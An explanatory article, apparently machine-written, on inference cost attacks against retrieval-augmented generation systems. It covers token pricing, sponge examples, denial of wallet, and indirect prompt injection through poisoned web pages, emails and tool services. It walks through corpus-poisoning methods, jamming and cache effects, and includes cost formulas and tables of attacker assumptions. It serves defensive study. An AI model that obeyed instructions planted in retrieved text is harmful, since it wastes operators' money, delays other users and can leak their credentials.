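# Inference cost attacks on retrieval-augmented generation systems

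## Retrieval-augmented generation and attacks on its running cost

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems answer a query by fetching documents and giving them to a language model along with the query. Chatbots that search the web and assistants that answer from a company's own files work this way. An inference cost attack is an attempt to make a model use more tokens, time, energy or money per request than the task needs. (Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes, and providers usually charge by the token.) Someone who can place text where a RAG system will fetch it may be able to mount such an attack without using the system.

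In an example from *OVERTHINK* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025), a user asks in what year the first human landed on Mars. The model receives an encyclopedia article about human missions to Mars and correctly answers that nobody has landed there yet, using 384 tokens. When the researchers add a laborious, unrelated task to the article, the model works through the task and gives the same correct answer, but uses 10,624 tokens, or 27.7 times as many. A subtler version, which disguises the task as part of the article's subject, uses 5,888. At $10 per million output tokens, the price Kumar and colleagues give for GPT-5, the first version raises the cost of the question from about 0.4 cents to 10.6 cents. The user notices at most a delay, and on a free or flat-rate service the operator pays the difference. The researchers gave the model the tampered article directly, so these figures show what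 happens once a system has fetched such a page and don't measure how often a system would fetch it.

### From query to answer

Before any query arrives, the operator builds an index. An embedding model turns each document or passage into a vector (a list of numbers), so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that lie close together. The collection can be very large. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) uses one collection of 2.6 million Wikipedia documents and another of 8.8 million web documents in its experiments.

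Some systems first use a language model to rephrase or expand the user's query, because users' questions are often too vague to search with (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, *SoK*, 2026). The retriever then embeds the query *Q* with the embedding model *E*, computes a similarity score sim(*E*(*Q*), *E*(*d*)) for the documents *d* in the index, and returns the *k* documents that score highest. Usually *k* is small; Shafran and colleagues used five. Many systems retrieve more documents than they need and pass them to a reranker, a slower model that compares each one with the query more closely and ranks the best ones first.

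The host, which is the operator's software that assembles prompts and calls the model and its tools, then joins the operator's instructions, the query and the chosen documents into one text. The model generates an answer from this text. The text can include a paragraph from a stranger's web page alongside the operator's instructions, and the model has no fully reliable way to tell which of them has authority.

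The pipeline just described retrieves once and then writes. A search agent is a model that works over several calls, deciding when to search again before it answers. In the formal description by Mishra and colleagues, the model chooses at each step whether to retrieve, reason, call a tool or stop. The results go into a working memory that the next step reads, and the loop runs until the model stops or reaches a step limit. A document fetched early can therefore affect how many more steps the model takes and how long each one lasts.

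### Where the tokens go

The number of tokens in a text depends on its spelling as well as its length. In an example from *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), the 16-letter word "athazagoraphobia" is four tokens, but seven with one letter wrong.

A model handles a request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it reads the prompt. All the tokens are already there, so the hardware can process many of them in parallel. In the second, called decode, the model writes its output one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. The model treats the probability of a text as a product of conditional probabilities:

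P(x₁, …, x_N) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_N | x₁, …, x_{N−1})

A language model needs all the preceding tokens to produce the next one, so generating a thousand tokens takes roughly a thousand passes through the model, while processing a thousand input tokens may take only one. Providers therefore charge more for output. Kumar and colleagues list GPT-5.5 Pro at $60 per million input tokens and $270 per million output tokens.

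As Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on*, a model stops decoding when it either produces the end-of-sequence token, a special marker that means the text is complete, or reaches a maximum output length set in advance. If it never produces the token, it keeps generating text until it reaches that limit.

Many current models also generate reasoning tokens, text in which they work through a problem before answering. Providers usually hide this text from the user and bill it as output. Its length depends on the problem and can range from a few hundred tokens for a simple factual question to twenty thousand for a long puzzle. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed can add cost here, because the hidden text can grow while the visible answer stays the same.

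### How outside text gets in and takes effect

Indirect prompt injection means putting instructions in material that a model will read on someone else's behalf, such as a web page, an email or a comment in a code repository. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term. The attack works because a model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text and may act on either. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated it on mock applications they built and on Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4. Instructions in a page's HTML comments, which visitors do not see, were enough to steer the chatbot. They also found that Bing Chat's filters stopped certain malicious prompts when a user typed them but not when they were inside a page.

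An attacker must first get a document retrieved, which is the aim of corpus poisoning. A poisoned document is one that the attacker has altered or written for this purpose, and its retrieval rate is the share of target queries for which the system retrieves it. Shafran and colleagues trace the practice to search engine optimization, where site owners tune their pages to rank highly for chosen searches. If the retriever uses embeddings, the attacker needs text whose vector is close to that of the expected query. In tests by Shafran and colleagues, documents that contained the target query word for word reached the top five more than 97% of the time, and never came up for the other queries tested. The test assumes that the attacker knows how the user will phrase the question, which is plausible for a standard questionnaire or a query built into a product, but less so for open conversation.

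A poisoned document may carry an injected instruction, but it can also consist only of plausible false statements. A filter that looks for commands would miss the second kind because it contains none.

### From sponge examples to poisoned pages

Research on inputs designed to waste a model's time and energy predates current chatbots. Shumailov and colleagues observed that a neural network can need very different amounts of time and energy to process two inputs of the same size, and they searched for the worst ones, which they called sponge examples. When they had a model's parameters, they used its gradients to search. Otherwise, they sent it many inputs, measured the time or energy each one took, and bred new inputs from those that took the most. On language models, sponge examples often increased both energy use and delay thirtyfold, though image models were much less susceptible. A 50-character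 input to Microsoft's Azure translator raised its response time from 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds. As a defense, they proposed that designers limit worst-case consumption instead of planning for the average case.

The financial side of the problem came from cloud computing, where a denial-of-wallet attack runs up the victim's bill, with or without causing an outage. In PortSwigger's *Attackers look to drain their victims’ cloud computing resources*, the security consultant Scott Piper traces the idea to a 2008 blog post on "economic denial of sustainability" and the phrase to a Twitter user in 2013. The idea took hold with serverless computing, in which a developer uploads small functions and the cloud provider runs them on demand and charges for the running time. A flood of requests that would once have crashed a server now makes the platform add capacity, and the developer pays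 for it.

Kelly, Glavin and Barrett (2021), in *Denial of Wallet*, published the first academic analysis of the attack. They argued that an attacker doesn't need to flood a service with requests. A program that calls a function indefinitely, but too slowly for any firewall rule to flag, can run up a bill while looking like ordinary traffic. They also noted that a timeout or a cap on requests limits the bill, but an attacker who uses up the allowance shuts out legitimate users, which turns a denial of wallet into a denial of service. Token limits and spending caps on language models involve the same trade-off.

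Sponge examples did not transfer well to modern chatbots. According to Dong and colleagues, the original method exploited a component that today's models lack, and newer ways of splitting text into tokens made related attacks that relied on misspellings less effective. Their own attack, Engorgio, uses prompts optimized to make the end-of-sequence token, which stops generation, improbable at every position in the text. On 13 open models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, it made outputs roughly 2 to 13 times longer than normal. On the base models (those without further training to follow instructions), the attack typically filled 90% or more of the permitted length, while normal queries filled between 0 and 40%. The tested models are small by 2026 standards, and the main tests assumed that the attacker had a copy of the model's parameters. The attacker also had to submit the prompt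 as a user of the service.

Work published in 2025 and 2026 dropped this last requirement. Greshake and colleagues had already noted in 2023 that injected text could slow a model down by telling it to carry out a time-consuming task in the background. In work first released in February 2025, Kumar and colleagues hid such tasks in the material a model consults. In *Inference Cost Attacks for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested, among other strategies, documents that contradict the facts a model needs, and made each document compete for a place in the search results. They present their study as the first on the cost vulnerability of RAG systems. This claim seems overstated given the earlier work, but making the documents win retrieval is a new contribution.

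When the attack is in retrieved text instead of the attacker's own prompt, ordinary users send the expensive requests. The attacker may query the system, or a similar one, while preparing a document, but can stop once it is in place because users trigger the attack by asking ordinary questions. One page can affect everyone whose query retrieves it. The usual defenses against denial of wallet look for a caller who behaves badly, but these users are behaving normally, so blocking their accounts or throttling their addresses would only penalize customers. The attack raises the cost of each request without necessarily changing the number of requests, so an operator who monitors only traffic could miss it until the bill arrives.

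### Attacks that change or withhold the answer

Most earlier work on poisoning RAG systems aimed to make the system give a wrong answer. The best-known example is PoisonedRAG, by Zou and colleagues, which plants documents that lead the model to give a reply the attacker has chosen. An inference cost attack, by contrast, usually aims for answer preservation, meaning that the system still gives the correct answer with no visible trace of the attack. The attacker avoids wrong answers because they might prompt a complaint, which could lead someone to the planted document.

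A comparison by Liu and colleagues suggests that wrong answers and higher running costs are largely separate kinds of damage in practice. They ran PoisonedRAG against qwen-turbo on 100 questions. The system retrieved the poisoned document for 77 of them and lost the correct answer in 41 of those cases. The average token consumption ratio (tokens used with the poisoned document divided by tokens used without it) was only 1.66. Paradox, another answer-changing attack, imitates the style of the sources a system tends to cite. It spoiled 58 of the 60 answers it reached but raised the ratio to just 1.08. An operator who checks only the accuracy of answers therefore has a fair chance of catching these attacks but is unlikely to catch one that raises token use without changing the answers.

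Jamming stops the system from answering. Shafran and colleagues added a single "blocker" document to a collection, which made the system refuse to answer the target question, ostensibly because it lacked information or because a reply would be unsafe. A business might use this to keep bad reviews out of AI-written summaries. The attack attracts little attention because models often refuse anyway and a refusal contains no claim that a reader could check. On open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, blockers optimized against each system jammed between 28% and 73% of the queries that it had previously answered. There is little evidence on how well jamming works against larger commercial models of the time. In a trial with ten queries per model, the attack succeeded on 30% of queries for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash and on 10% for GPT-4o.

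*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later variant that avoids open refusals. The attack generates documents that lead a model to give a fluent, coherent reply with no useful information, which the paper calls a soft failure. This is harder to spot than a refusal, and the paper reports that the attack withstands common countermeasures such as filtering out text with improbable wording. Both attacks make answers less useful and do not depend on making them more expensive.

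### Reported incidents

There is little public evidence of real denial-of-wallet attacks. Kelly and colleagues wrote in 2021 that nobody had publicly recorded one. In *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures*, Dorsett, Mann and colleagues (2025) still found detailed reports scarce, which they attribute to cloud providers and companies keeping quiet. They add that slow attacks are hard to tell from legitimate use, so some victims may never have known they were attacked. Both papers deal with serverless functions. The measurements above of attacks through retrieval come from researchers' own experiments, which show that the attack can work but not how often anyone has tried it on a live service.

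## Working out what each stage of a query costs

An operator can estimate what an attack would cost from its own prices and settings. For a system that retrieves once and then answers, the cost of a query is

C = C_embed + C_search + m × c_pair + p_in × (T_query + T_retrieved) + p_out × (T_reasoning + T_answer)

C_embed is the cost of turning the query into a vector, and C_search is the cost of searching the index. The reranker compares *m* candidate documents with the query, at a cost of c_pair each. T_query is the number of tokens in the query and the operator's instructions, and T_retrieved is the number in the retrieved text. The provider charges p_in for each of these input tokens and p_out for each reasoning or answer token. An operator that runs its own model pays for GPU time instead, but can convert that into a cost per token and use the same formula.

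The time a query takes has a similar form:

L = t_embed + t_search + m × t_pair + t_wait + t_prefill + (T_reasoning + T_answer) / r

Here t_wait is the time the request spends queuing for the model, t_prefill is the time the model takes to process the prompt, and *r* is the number of tokens it generates per second.

### A worked example

Suppose the model costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and generates 100 tokens a second. The table leaves out the stages before generation, which are usually cheap by comparison.

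| | Normal query | Inflated query |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Output tokens | 850 | 7,400 |
| Input cost | $0.0160 | $0.0160 |
| Output cost | $0.0085 | $0.0740 |
| Total cost | $0.0245 | $0.0900 |
| Generation time | 8.5 seconds | 74 seconds |

Output and generation time grow by a factor of 8.7, but the bill grows only by a factor of 3.7 because the input costs the same as before. If output makes up a share *s* of the normal bill (35% here) and an attack multiplies the output by *g*, the bill grows by a factor of 1 + s(g − 1). In a system with shorter prompts, output would make up a larger share of the bill, so the same increase in output would raise the bill by a larger factor.

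The total number of input and output tokens grows only 1.7 times. A token consumption ratio is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which tokens it counts. Liu and colleagues count output tokens as a proxy for cost. The largest increase they report, 13.12 times, would multiply the bill in this example by 5.2.

The operator also needs to know how many queries the attack affects. Each inflated query costs an extra 6.55 cents. If one query in ten retrieves the poisoned document, the average cost rises by about 27%, from 2.45 cents to 3.1 cents. For a service that answers 100,000 queries a day, the attack adds $655 a day.

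### Embedding, search and reranking

The stages before generation are fast on suitable hardware. *RAGMark* (2026) timed them on two Nvidia A100 GPUs, using an index of 9.2 million Wikipedia passages. Embedding the query took about 7 milliseconds, and searching the index took 7 to 27 milliseconds. A small reranker took about 7 milliseconds for one passage and 24 milliseconds for ten. Together, these stages would add less than a tenth of a second to the 8.5 seconds in the example.

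Search can take orders of magnitude longer if the index is too large for GPU memory. *Towards Understanding Systems Trade-offs in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Model Inference* (2024) found that adding retrieval nearly doubled the wait for the first token but added less than half a second, taking it from 495 to 965 milliseconds. Retrieval times varied widely.

A planted document adds little work to the first two stages. The embedding model reads only the user's query. An exact search compares the query with every vector in the index, so a few more documents among millions make no noticeable difference to how long it takes. Approximate search, which examines only the most promising parts of the index, might be easier to slow down. An attacker could in principle crowd many vectors into one region, so that searches there have to make more comparisons.

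There is little evidence on whether attackers can slow vector search by planting vectors. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) describes an attack that plants vectors which turn up in the results of many queries. Approximate indexes were no more resistant than exact ones, but the tests measured which vectors came back, not how long the search took. The closest timing evidence is for ALEX, a different kind of index that uses learned models to look up sorted keys. In *Poisoning Learned Index Structures* (2026), hostile insertions slowed ALEX by a factor of up to 2.7 to 2.8. If vector search slowed down as much, a 27-millisecond search would take about 75 milliseconds.

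Query expansion can use more compute than search because a language model has to write the new query. *RAGO* (2025) found that using an 8-billion-parameter model to rewrite a 32-token question made the wait for the first token 2.4 times as long, while a small reranker had almost no effect. Longer rewrites also add input tokens. In tests on programming tasks, *Not All RAGs Are Created Equal* (2026) found that elaborated queries added 987 tokens, about as many as two or three extra documents. A planted document can't affect this stage if the rewriting model receives only the user's question. If the host also gives the model earlier search results or a conversation that quotes them, the document could lengthen the rewrite.

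The operator sets the number of candidates for reranking, so a document can add work only to its own comparison, by being long. Rerankers usually cut off text beyond a maximum length, which limits this extra work. The choice of reranker affects processing time much more than document length does. *Not All RAGs Are Created Equal* measured 815 milliseconds for a large reranker, compared with less than 10 for a keyword search. *SilentRetrieval* (2026), which recommends reranking as a defense against planted passages, puts the added delay at 100 to 200 milliseconds.

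Some systems use a general language model as the reranker, which is riskier because such a model generates text. A planted document could contain instructions that make the model write far more than a ranking. The document would only have to be among the candidates, so it could raise the cost without reaching the model that answers. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025) shows that planted text can manipulate the order these models produce, but its attack targets the ranking, not the cost. An operator can largely prevent the extra cost by capping the reranker's output at the few tokens a ranking needs.

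Research on RAG security has rarely examined cost. Nouyep, Salva and Puys (2026), in *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, catalogued 38 attacks from 43 publications and classed only two as degradation, the category that mainly concerns availability. They left out unbounded consumption because they considered it an issue of the language model's resources and not specific to RAG. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, group attacks by whether they target accuracy, privacy or fairness, with no category for cost. The lack of published cost attacks on a stage is therefore weak evidence that the stage is safe.

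### Retrieved text, output and rounds

If a system retrieves *k* chunks of at most *ℓ* tokens each, the retrieved text cannot exceed k × ℓ tokens, whatever an attacker writes. In *Practical RAG Evaluation* (2025), each candidate averages about 515 tokens, including the question and some metadata. The 8,000-token prompt in the example would hold about fifteen such candidates.

An attacker can still fill a chunk up to its limit. The passages in *RAGMark* average 215.5 words, but the limit is 512, so a planted passage could be more than twice as long as the one it displaces. At $2 per million tokens, the extra 300 words would cost less than a tenth of a cent. Unusual spellings could add somewhat more if the limit counts words, which is a reason to set it in tokens. The limit no longer caps the added cost if the host uses search results only to find documents and then loads each one in full.

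Longer input also takes longer to process. In *RAGMark*'s tests, Llama 3 8B, a small open model, took 64 milliseconds to produce its first token with no retrieved passages, 185 with five and 322 with ten. The time spent generating the short answers rose from 84 to 204 milliseconds, partly because the model attends to the whole prompt for every token it writes. An operator can limit these increases too by fixing the number and size of the passages.

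The limit on output is much looser, because the maximum length must allow for the longest legitimate answer. Extra input does not by itself make the output longer. In *Not All RAGs Are Created Equal*, retrieval roughly tripled the input on one task, from 1,760 to 5,781 tokens, but output length stayed stable.

The instructions in the text affect cost more than its length does. One of the *RAGMark* tests called the same model twice, with ten retrieved passages each time. The first prompt asked for an expanded answer and the second for a short fact. The wait for the first token was almost the same, at 291 and 281 milliseconds, but generation took 867 milliseconds in the first call and 102 in the second. The researchers wrote those instructions themselves, acting as the operator. Retrieved text can have a larger effect. Kumar and colleagues used it to increase the number of reasoning tokens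 by up to 46 times.

A search agent may also have no fixed limit on the number of rounds, and the operator pays for every call. This is expensive even without an attack. *LatentRAG* (2026) reports that two search agents, Search-R1 and AutoRefine, took about 15 times as long as single-step RAG on average, and spent about 90% of that time generating thoughts and new search queries. Each call may also process the results of earlier calls again, so k × ℓ no longer limits the total input.

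### Ingestion and graph building

The operator pays to index a document when it enters the collection, whether or not anyone retrieves it. An ordinary system splits the text and embeds each chunk once, which is cheap. Graph-based systems such as GraphRAG and LightRAG also have a language model read every chunk and list the people, things and relationships it mentions. They then combine these lists into a searchable graph.

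*UniGFM-RAG* (2026) reports using about 4.8 million tokens to build a graph from 1,000 documents, and says that LightRAG and GraphRAG use more. At the prices in the example, 4.8 million tokens would cost $9.60 if all were input and $48 if all were output. Indexing one document therefore costs roughly 1 to 5 cents, comparable to answering a query. Someone who submitted 100,000 ordinary documents would cost the operator about $1,000 to $5,000 in indexing alone.

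A hostile document might cost more to index than an ordinary one. *TERAG* (2025) identifies output tokens as the most critical factor in the cost of building a graph, and output length depends on the document's content. A page dense with names and relationships would produce a long list, and a page with injected instructions might make the model write even more. The operator can limit the size of each document and the output of each extraction call, but the total cost still depends on how many documents outsiders can submit and how often the system reindexes them after changes.

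Published attacks on this stage target the system's answers rather than its costs. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) cites work in which changing a few words of the source text altered the graph enough to corrupt later answers. *GraphRAG under Fire* (2025) found that graph indexing weakens existing poisoning attacks but also lets an attacker write one text that targets several queries at once. Targeting several queries with one text would also help an attacker trying to raise costs, though neither paper measures this.

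### Caches that an attacker could cause to miss

A semantic cache stores finished answers and returns one without running the model when a new query is similar enough to an old one. This limits the damage from a poisoned document, because the operator pays to generate the inflated answer once and can then reuse it. The document's author does not write the queries, so they have no direct way to make them miss the cache. But if the operator discards stored answers whenever a source changes, an attacker could edit a page repeatedly to force the system to generate them again.

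Known attacks on semantic caches try to cause false hits. In *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026), the attacker crafts a query that the cache mistakes for someone else's, so that the other user receives the wrong stored answer. *LaCache* (2026) points out that an operator could stop such attacks by switching the cache off, but would lose all the savings. An attack meant to cause wrong answers could therefore also raise costs if the operator responded by switching the cache off.

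A prompt cache, also called a prefix cache, reduces the computation needed to process the input. As a model processes a prompt, it computes keys and values for each token and uses them when processing later tokens. Serving software can keep these keys and values in GPU memory and reuse them for another prompt that begins with exactly the same tokens. The operator's instructions usually come first, so they benefit most. Retrieved passages vary from query to query, and according to *CacheClip* (2025), prefix caching usually helps only with the first of them.

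A poisoned document that ranked first would therefore prevent reuse of everything after it, even if the remaining passages were unchanged. Ordinary changes in ranking already have this effect. *CacheWeaver* (2026) describes two requests that share 80% of their documents but have no reusable prefix because the documents appear in a different order. In tests by *ContextPilot* (2025), a standard cache had a hit rate of about 7%, and a system that reorganized the context to increase reuse reached about 34%. Even if cached tokens were free, losing a 34% hit rate would add only about half a cent to the example query, far less than the attacker could add by lengthening the output.

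Customers who share a cache can do more damage to one another. In *Preserving Admission Responsibility in Multi-Tenant Large Language Model Prefix Caches*, Wang and Buyya (2026) simulated a client that kept sending long, new prompts, which pushed another client's saved state out of memory. With the largest cache they tested, the victim's hit ratio was 4.92% under the usual policy of discarding whatever has gone unused longest, and 84.87% when the client filling the cache lost its own entries first. The attacker controlled its own requests and their timing, which the author of a poisoned document does not. Such a document could still cause a weaker version of the problem, because long outputs also take up memory that the cache could use.

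### How slow requests delay other users

A GPU serves many requests at once in a batch. In older systems, a batch ended only when its longest request did, so one slow answer held up all the others. Current serving software uses continuous batching, which admits a waiting request as soon as any running one finishes. A slow request then occupies one place in the batch for longer, while short requests continue to use the other places.

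Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, tested how well this protects other users. They ran Qwen3-8B with the serving software vLLM on a 48 GB GPU, in batches of 16. When 50 to 75% of requests were designed to produce very long outputs, normal users waited only about 3 to 5.7% longer for their first token. Each later token took about 7% longer because all running requests share the same memory bandwidth.

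This protection weakens when the GPU runs out of memory for attention state. If a server admits requests strictly in order and the first one in the queue needs more memory than is free, every request behind it waits, including those that would fit. The server may also interrupt a running request to free its memory, then recompute the lost state or copy it back later, which adds work when the server is busiest.

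Long outputs increase the demand for memory because each request holds more state and holds it for longer. In the worked example, a normal request holds state for an average of about 8,400 tokens over 8.5 seconds, and an inflated one for about 11,700 tokens over 74 seconds. The inflated request therefore uses about 12 times as much memory over time, although its output is only 8.7 times as long. If one query in ten retrieves the poisoned document, the average demand for this memory roughly doubles, while the token bill rises by only 27%. A server whose memory was already more than half full might then start to queue requests.

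Wang and colleagues built an attack around this limit. The attacker, an ordinary customer, estimates how full the memory is from how quickly it receives responses, and sends just enough requests to keep the memory full. The average wait for the first token rose from 0.15 to 11.05 seconds on Qwen3-8B and from 0.13 to 97.83 seconds on Gemma 3 12B. Someone who only plants documents cannot time requests this precisely, so these figures probably overstate the delay that planted documents could cause.

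The older attacks in the same experiments are a better comparison. They sent requests at fixed intervals, regardless of how full the memory was. Dong and colleagues' Engorgio prompts barely changed the wait on any of the three models. ExtendAttack, which lengthens a model's reasoning, raised it to 0.85 seconds on Qwen3-8B, 10.55 on Gemma 3 12B and 13.29 on a small DeepSeek-R1 model. Attacks that ignore the server's state can therefore cause serious delays if their outputs fill the memory, which weakens the paper's broader claim that such attacks are largely ineffective against modern serving systems.

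Spreading the model over four GPUs instead of two greatly reduced the delays caused by an attack of the same strength, and eight GPUs had enough spare memory to neutralize the attack. An operator who adds GPUs as a defense pays for them even when no attack is under way.

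## Finding out who can put text into the pipeline

The damage from a poisoned document depends on how many queries retrieve it. An operator therefore needs to know which sources its system reads, who can write to each one, and how often text from each one reaches the model. Sources within one system can differ a lot. For example, a company's assistant might read both manuals that only staff can edit and support tickets that any customer can submit.

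### Entry points

Anyone can publish a web page, but a system that searches the live web will fetch it only if the search engine ranks it highly. Adding text to a page that already ranks highly is easier. Wikipedia lets visitors edit its articles, and Reddit and most forums let them add comments.

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source research agents, which run many searches and then write a report. Sites with user-written content supplied 17 to 23% of the pages retrieved, and the same pages from these sites kept coming up. The agents fetched the most frequently retrieved one for each topic in 57 to 76% of runs, so an attacker would need to know only the topic, not the question. These figures are probably high for ordinary traffic, because the researchers chose topics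 on which people often ask forums for advice and picked the pages by watching the agents' searches.

Because Reddit blocks simple page downloads, the agents usually saw only a search snippet of about 25 words from the site. The researchers needed 13 words to promote a made-up product, but a snippet leaves little room for a laborious task. A system that loads whole threads gives an attacker more space.

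Operators also download ready-made collections. *DRAINCODE* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who publishes a collection of poisoned code on a hub such as Hugging Face, where developers share models and datasets. The attacker needs no access to the victim's system, but a developer has to choose that collection for a coding assistant. The experiments start after the download, so they don't show how often developers would choose a poisoned collection.

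Customers can often add text to a system through ordinary channels, such as product reviews and support tickets (*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, 2026). Email is even easier to use, because an attacker needs only an address. In tests reported in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026), a user asked an assistant running on GPT-4o to summarize emails on a common subject, and a single poisoned email caused it to leak login keys in about 80% of trials. A cost attack could enter the same way, though a private mailbox usually serves only one user.

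The last entry point is a remote search or document service that the operator already trusts. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, assume that an attacker has gained control of such a service's results but not the host, its prompts or its credentials. They don't estimate how often this happens. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) studies a similar attacker, who runs a malicious tool server. Whatever the service returns can go straight to the model, so the attacker's text doesn't have to compete with other documents for a place in the results. A list of approved services would not catch the takeover, because the service keeps its name and address.

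### What published attacks assume

The studies also differ in what the attacker knows. In PoisonedRAG, each planted text combines a passage that gets it retrieved with a passage that supports a false answer. The black-box version needs no access to the system's internals and uses the expected query as the first passage. The white-box version uses the retriever's parameters to refine that passage.

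Access to the retriever's parameters adds little to the attack's success. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that the black-box version produced the attacker's answer for 62% of the target questions from Natural Questions and 81% of those from HotpotQA, two standard question sets. The white-box version did so for 64% and 79%. Keeping the parameters secret is therefore a weak defense against someone who knows what users will ask.

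Attacks on cost often rely on token counts as well. *CODE* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) generates contradictory documents and revises each one according to how many reasoning tokens it causes. *The RAG Paradox* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses the sources a system cites and needs neither the query nor token counts. In the table, "no" means the attack does not depend on that kind of access. All the attacks also require a way to place text in a source.

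| Attack | Knows the query | Has model weights | Sees citations | Sees token counts | Controls a service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | Yes | Retriever's | No | No | No |
| Choi and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Chang and colleagues | Yes | No, but can call the embedding model | No | No | No |
| Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov | Only the topic | No | No | No | No |
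| Kumar and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes, on the target or a similar model | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Zhang, Jia and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Wang, Wu and colleagues | No, guesses likely ones | Answering model's | No | No | No |
| Zhang, Xia and colleagues | Only what reaches the service | No | No | No | Yes |

An operator can use the table to judge which attacks apply to its system. Hiding token counts from users may not help much, because an attacker can develop a document on a similar model, using a paid API that reports them. Several attacks also work when the attacker doesn't know the query.

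### The RAG paradox

Many systems show citations so that users can check an answer. An attacker can also use these citations to learn which sites the system reads, a problem Choi and colleagues call the RAG paradox. The attacker can then look for cited sites that accept uploads and publish there. Citations also give the attacker examples of successful documents. In a study by Liu and colleagues, the attacker sometimes starts by rewriting a document that the system has just cited.

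Choi and colleagues tried this on ChatGPT and Perplexity. They invented people, published profiles of them on sites such as LinkedIn and Blogger, and then uploaded altered versions. Both systems used the altered documents for 99% of questions about these people. For rare animal species, which other websites also describe, the figure was 20% for ChatGPT and 40% for Perplexity. The invented people had almost no other coverage, so the 99% figure is weak evidence about ordinary topics. The researchers also asked only five questions about each person or species, and they were trying to cause wrong answers, not higher costs.

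Removing citations would take a useful check away from users without hiding the sources completely. The attacker described by Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov finds promising pages by running related searches on the same public search engine. Citations are also an incomplete record of what a model reads, because it can read a page without citing it. User-written sites made up 12.1% of citations from Gemini Deep Research and only 0.4% from OpenAI Deep Research, but the researchers could not see what either system had retrieved.

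### Retrieval as a precondition

A document that no query retrieves adds nothing to the cost of answering. Liu and colleagues build this into their measure of an attack. If the system retrieves the document for a share *R* of queries, and the document multiplies token use by an average of *g* when retrieved, the average token consumption ratio over all queries is

R × g + (1 − R)

A document that multiplies token use by ten would raise this average to only 1.27 at a retrieval rate of 3%, but to 4.78 at 42%. These were the rates that they measured on two of their three datasets for a generic decoy problem, meaning a laborious task that has nothing to do with the query. The system, which used the Contriever embedding model and fetched five documents per query, never retrieved it on the third dataset. Documents aimed at retrieval did much better:

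| Planted document | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic decoy problem | 3% | 42% | 0% |
| Paradox, the attack by Choi and colleagues | 60% | 81% | 36% |
| PoisonedRAG | 77% | 99% | 51% |

Chang and colleagues planted malicious text without trying to match the query, and it never reached the top five results in any of 11 document collections, including HotpotQA's. They used different text and, by default, a different embedding model, which may explain why their result differs from the 42% above.

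An attacker who knows the query and can call the embedding model can overcome the barrier cheaply. Chang and colleagues added a short string of tokens, chosen by repeatedly testing candidates against the model, and reached near-perfect retrieval on most of the collections. With OpenAI's small embedding model, this cost about 21 cents per target query. In the worked example from the previous section, each inflated answer cost the operator an extra 6.55 cents, so four such answers would cost more than the attacker spent to get the document retrieved.

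The attack can fail if the attacker guesses the wrong embedding model. Strings that the researchers tuned on a small Qwen model worked only 10% of the time on OpenAI's model, although strings tuned on OpenAI's model worked 74% of the time on average across the models tested. An operator gains a little protection by not disclosing which embedding model it uses.

The collection's contents matter more than its size. A planted document has to outrank documents already in the collection, so it is more likely to be retrieved when few of them are relevant to the query. Chang and colleagues found that their attack failed most often when the fifth-best genuine document was already very similar to the query. Zhang, Xin and colleagues weakened PoisonedRAG by adding more texts with the correct answer to the Natural Questions collection. The black-box version's success rate fell from 62% to 11%, and then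 to 3% with a larger addition. The system also retrieved fewer of the planted texts, which suggests that the same measure would reduce cost attacks. However, one of the stronger attacks still succeeded on 44% of MS MARCO questions after the larger addition, so the defense is incomplete.

### From retrieval to the model

Many studies skip retrieval and put the attack text directly in the prompt. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how much this matters for attacks that try to make a shopping assistant recommend a particular product. In the system it tests, a retriever finds ten products, a language model reranks them, and a generator recommends three of the top five. The tests were run with both a keyword retriever and an embedding retriever.

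The researchers altered the descriptions of products that had originally ranked tenth after reranking, then reindexed them and ran the whole system. Without an attack, none of these products would have reached the generator. The table averages the results for the two retrievers. Its last column shows how often the attack succeeded when they guaranteed retrieval but kept the other stages.

| Type of attack text | Retrieved | Reached the generator | Recommended | Recommended with retrieval guaranteed |
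|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instruction | 59% | 21% | 15% | 44% |
| Text refined by a language model (three attacks) | 92% | 57% | 47% | 54% |
| Strings optimized with a model's gradients (three attacks) | 75% | 4% | 1% | 2% |
| Average of all seven attacks | 80% | 29% | 23% | 30% |

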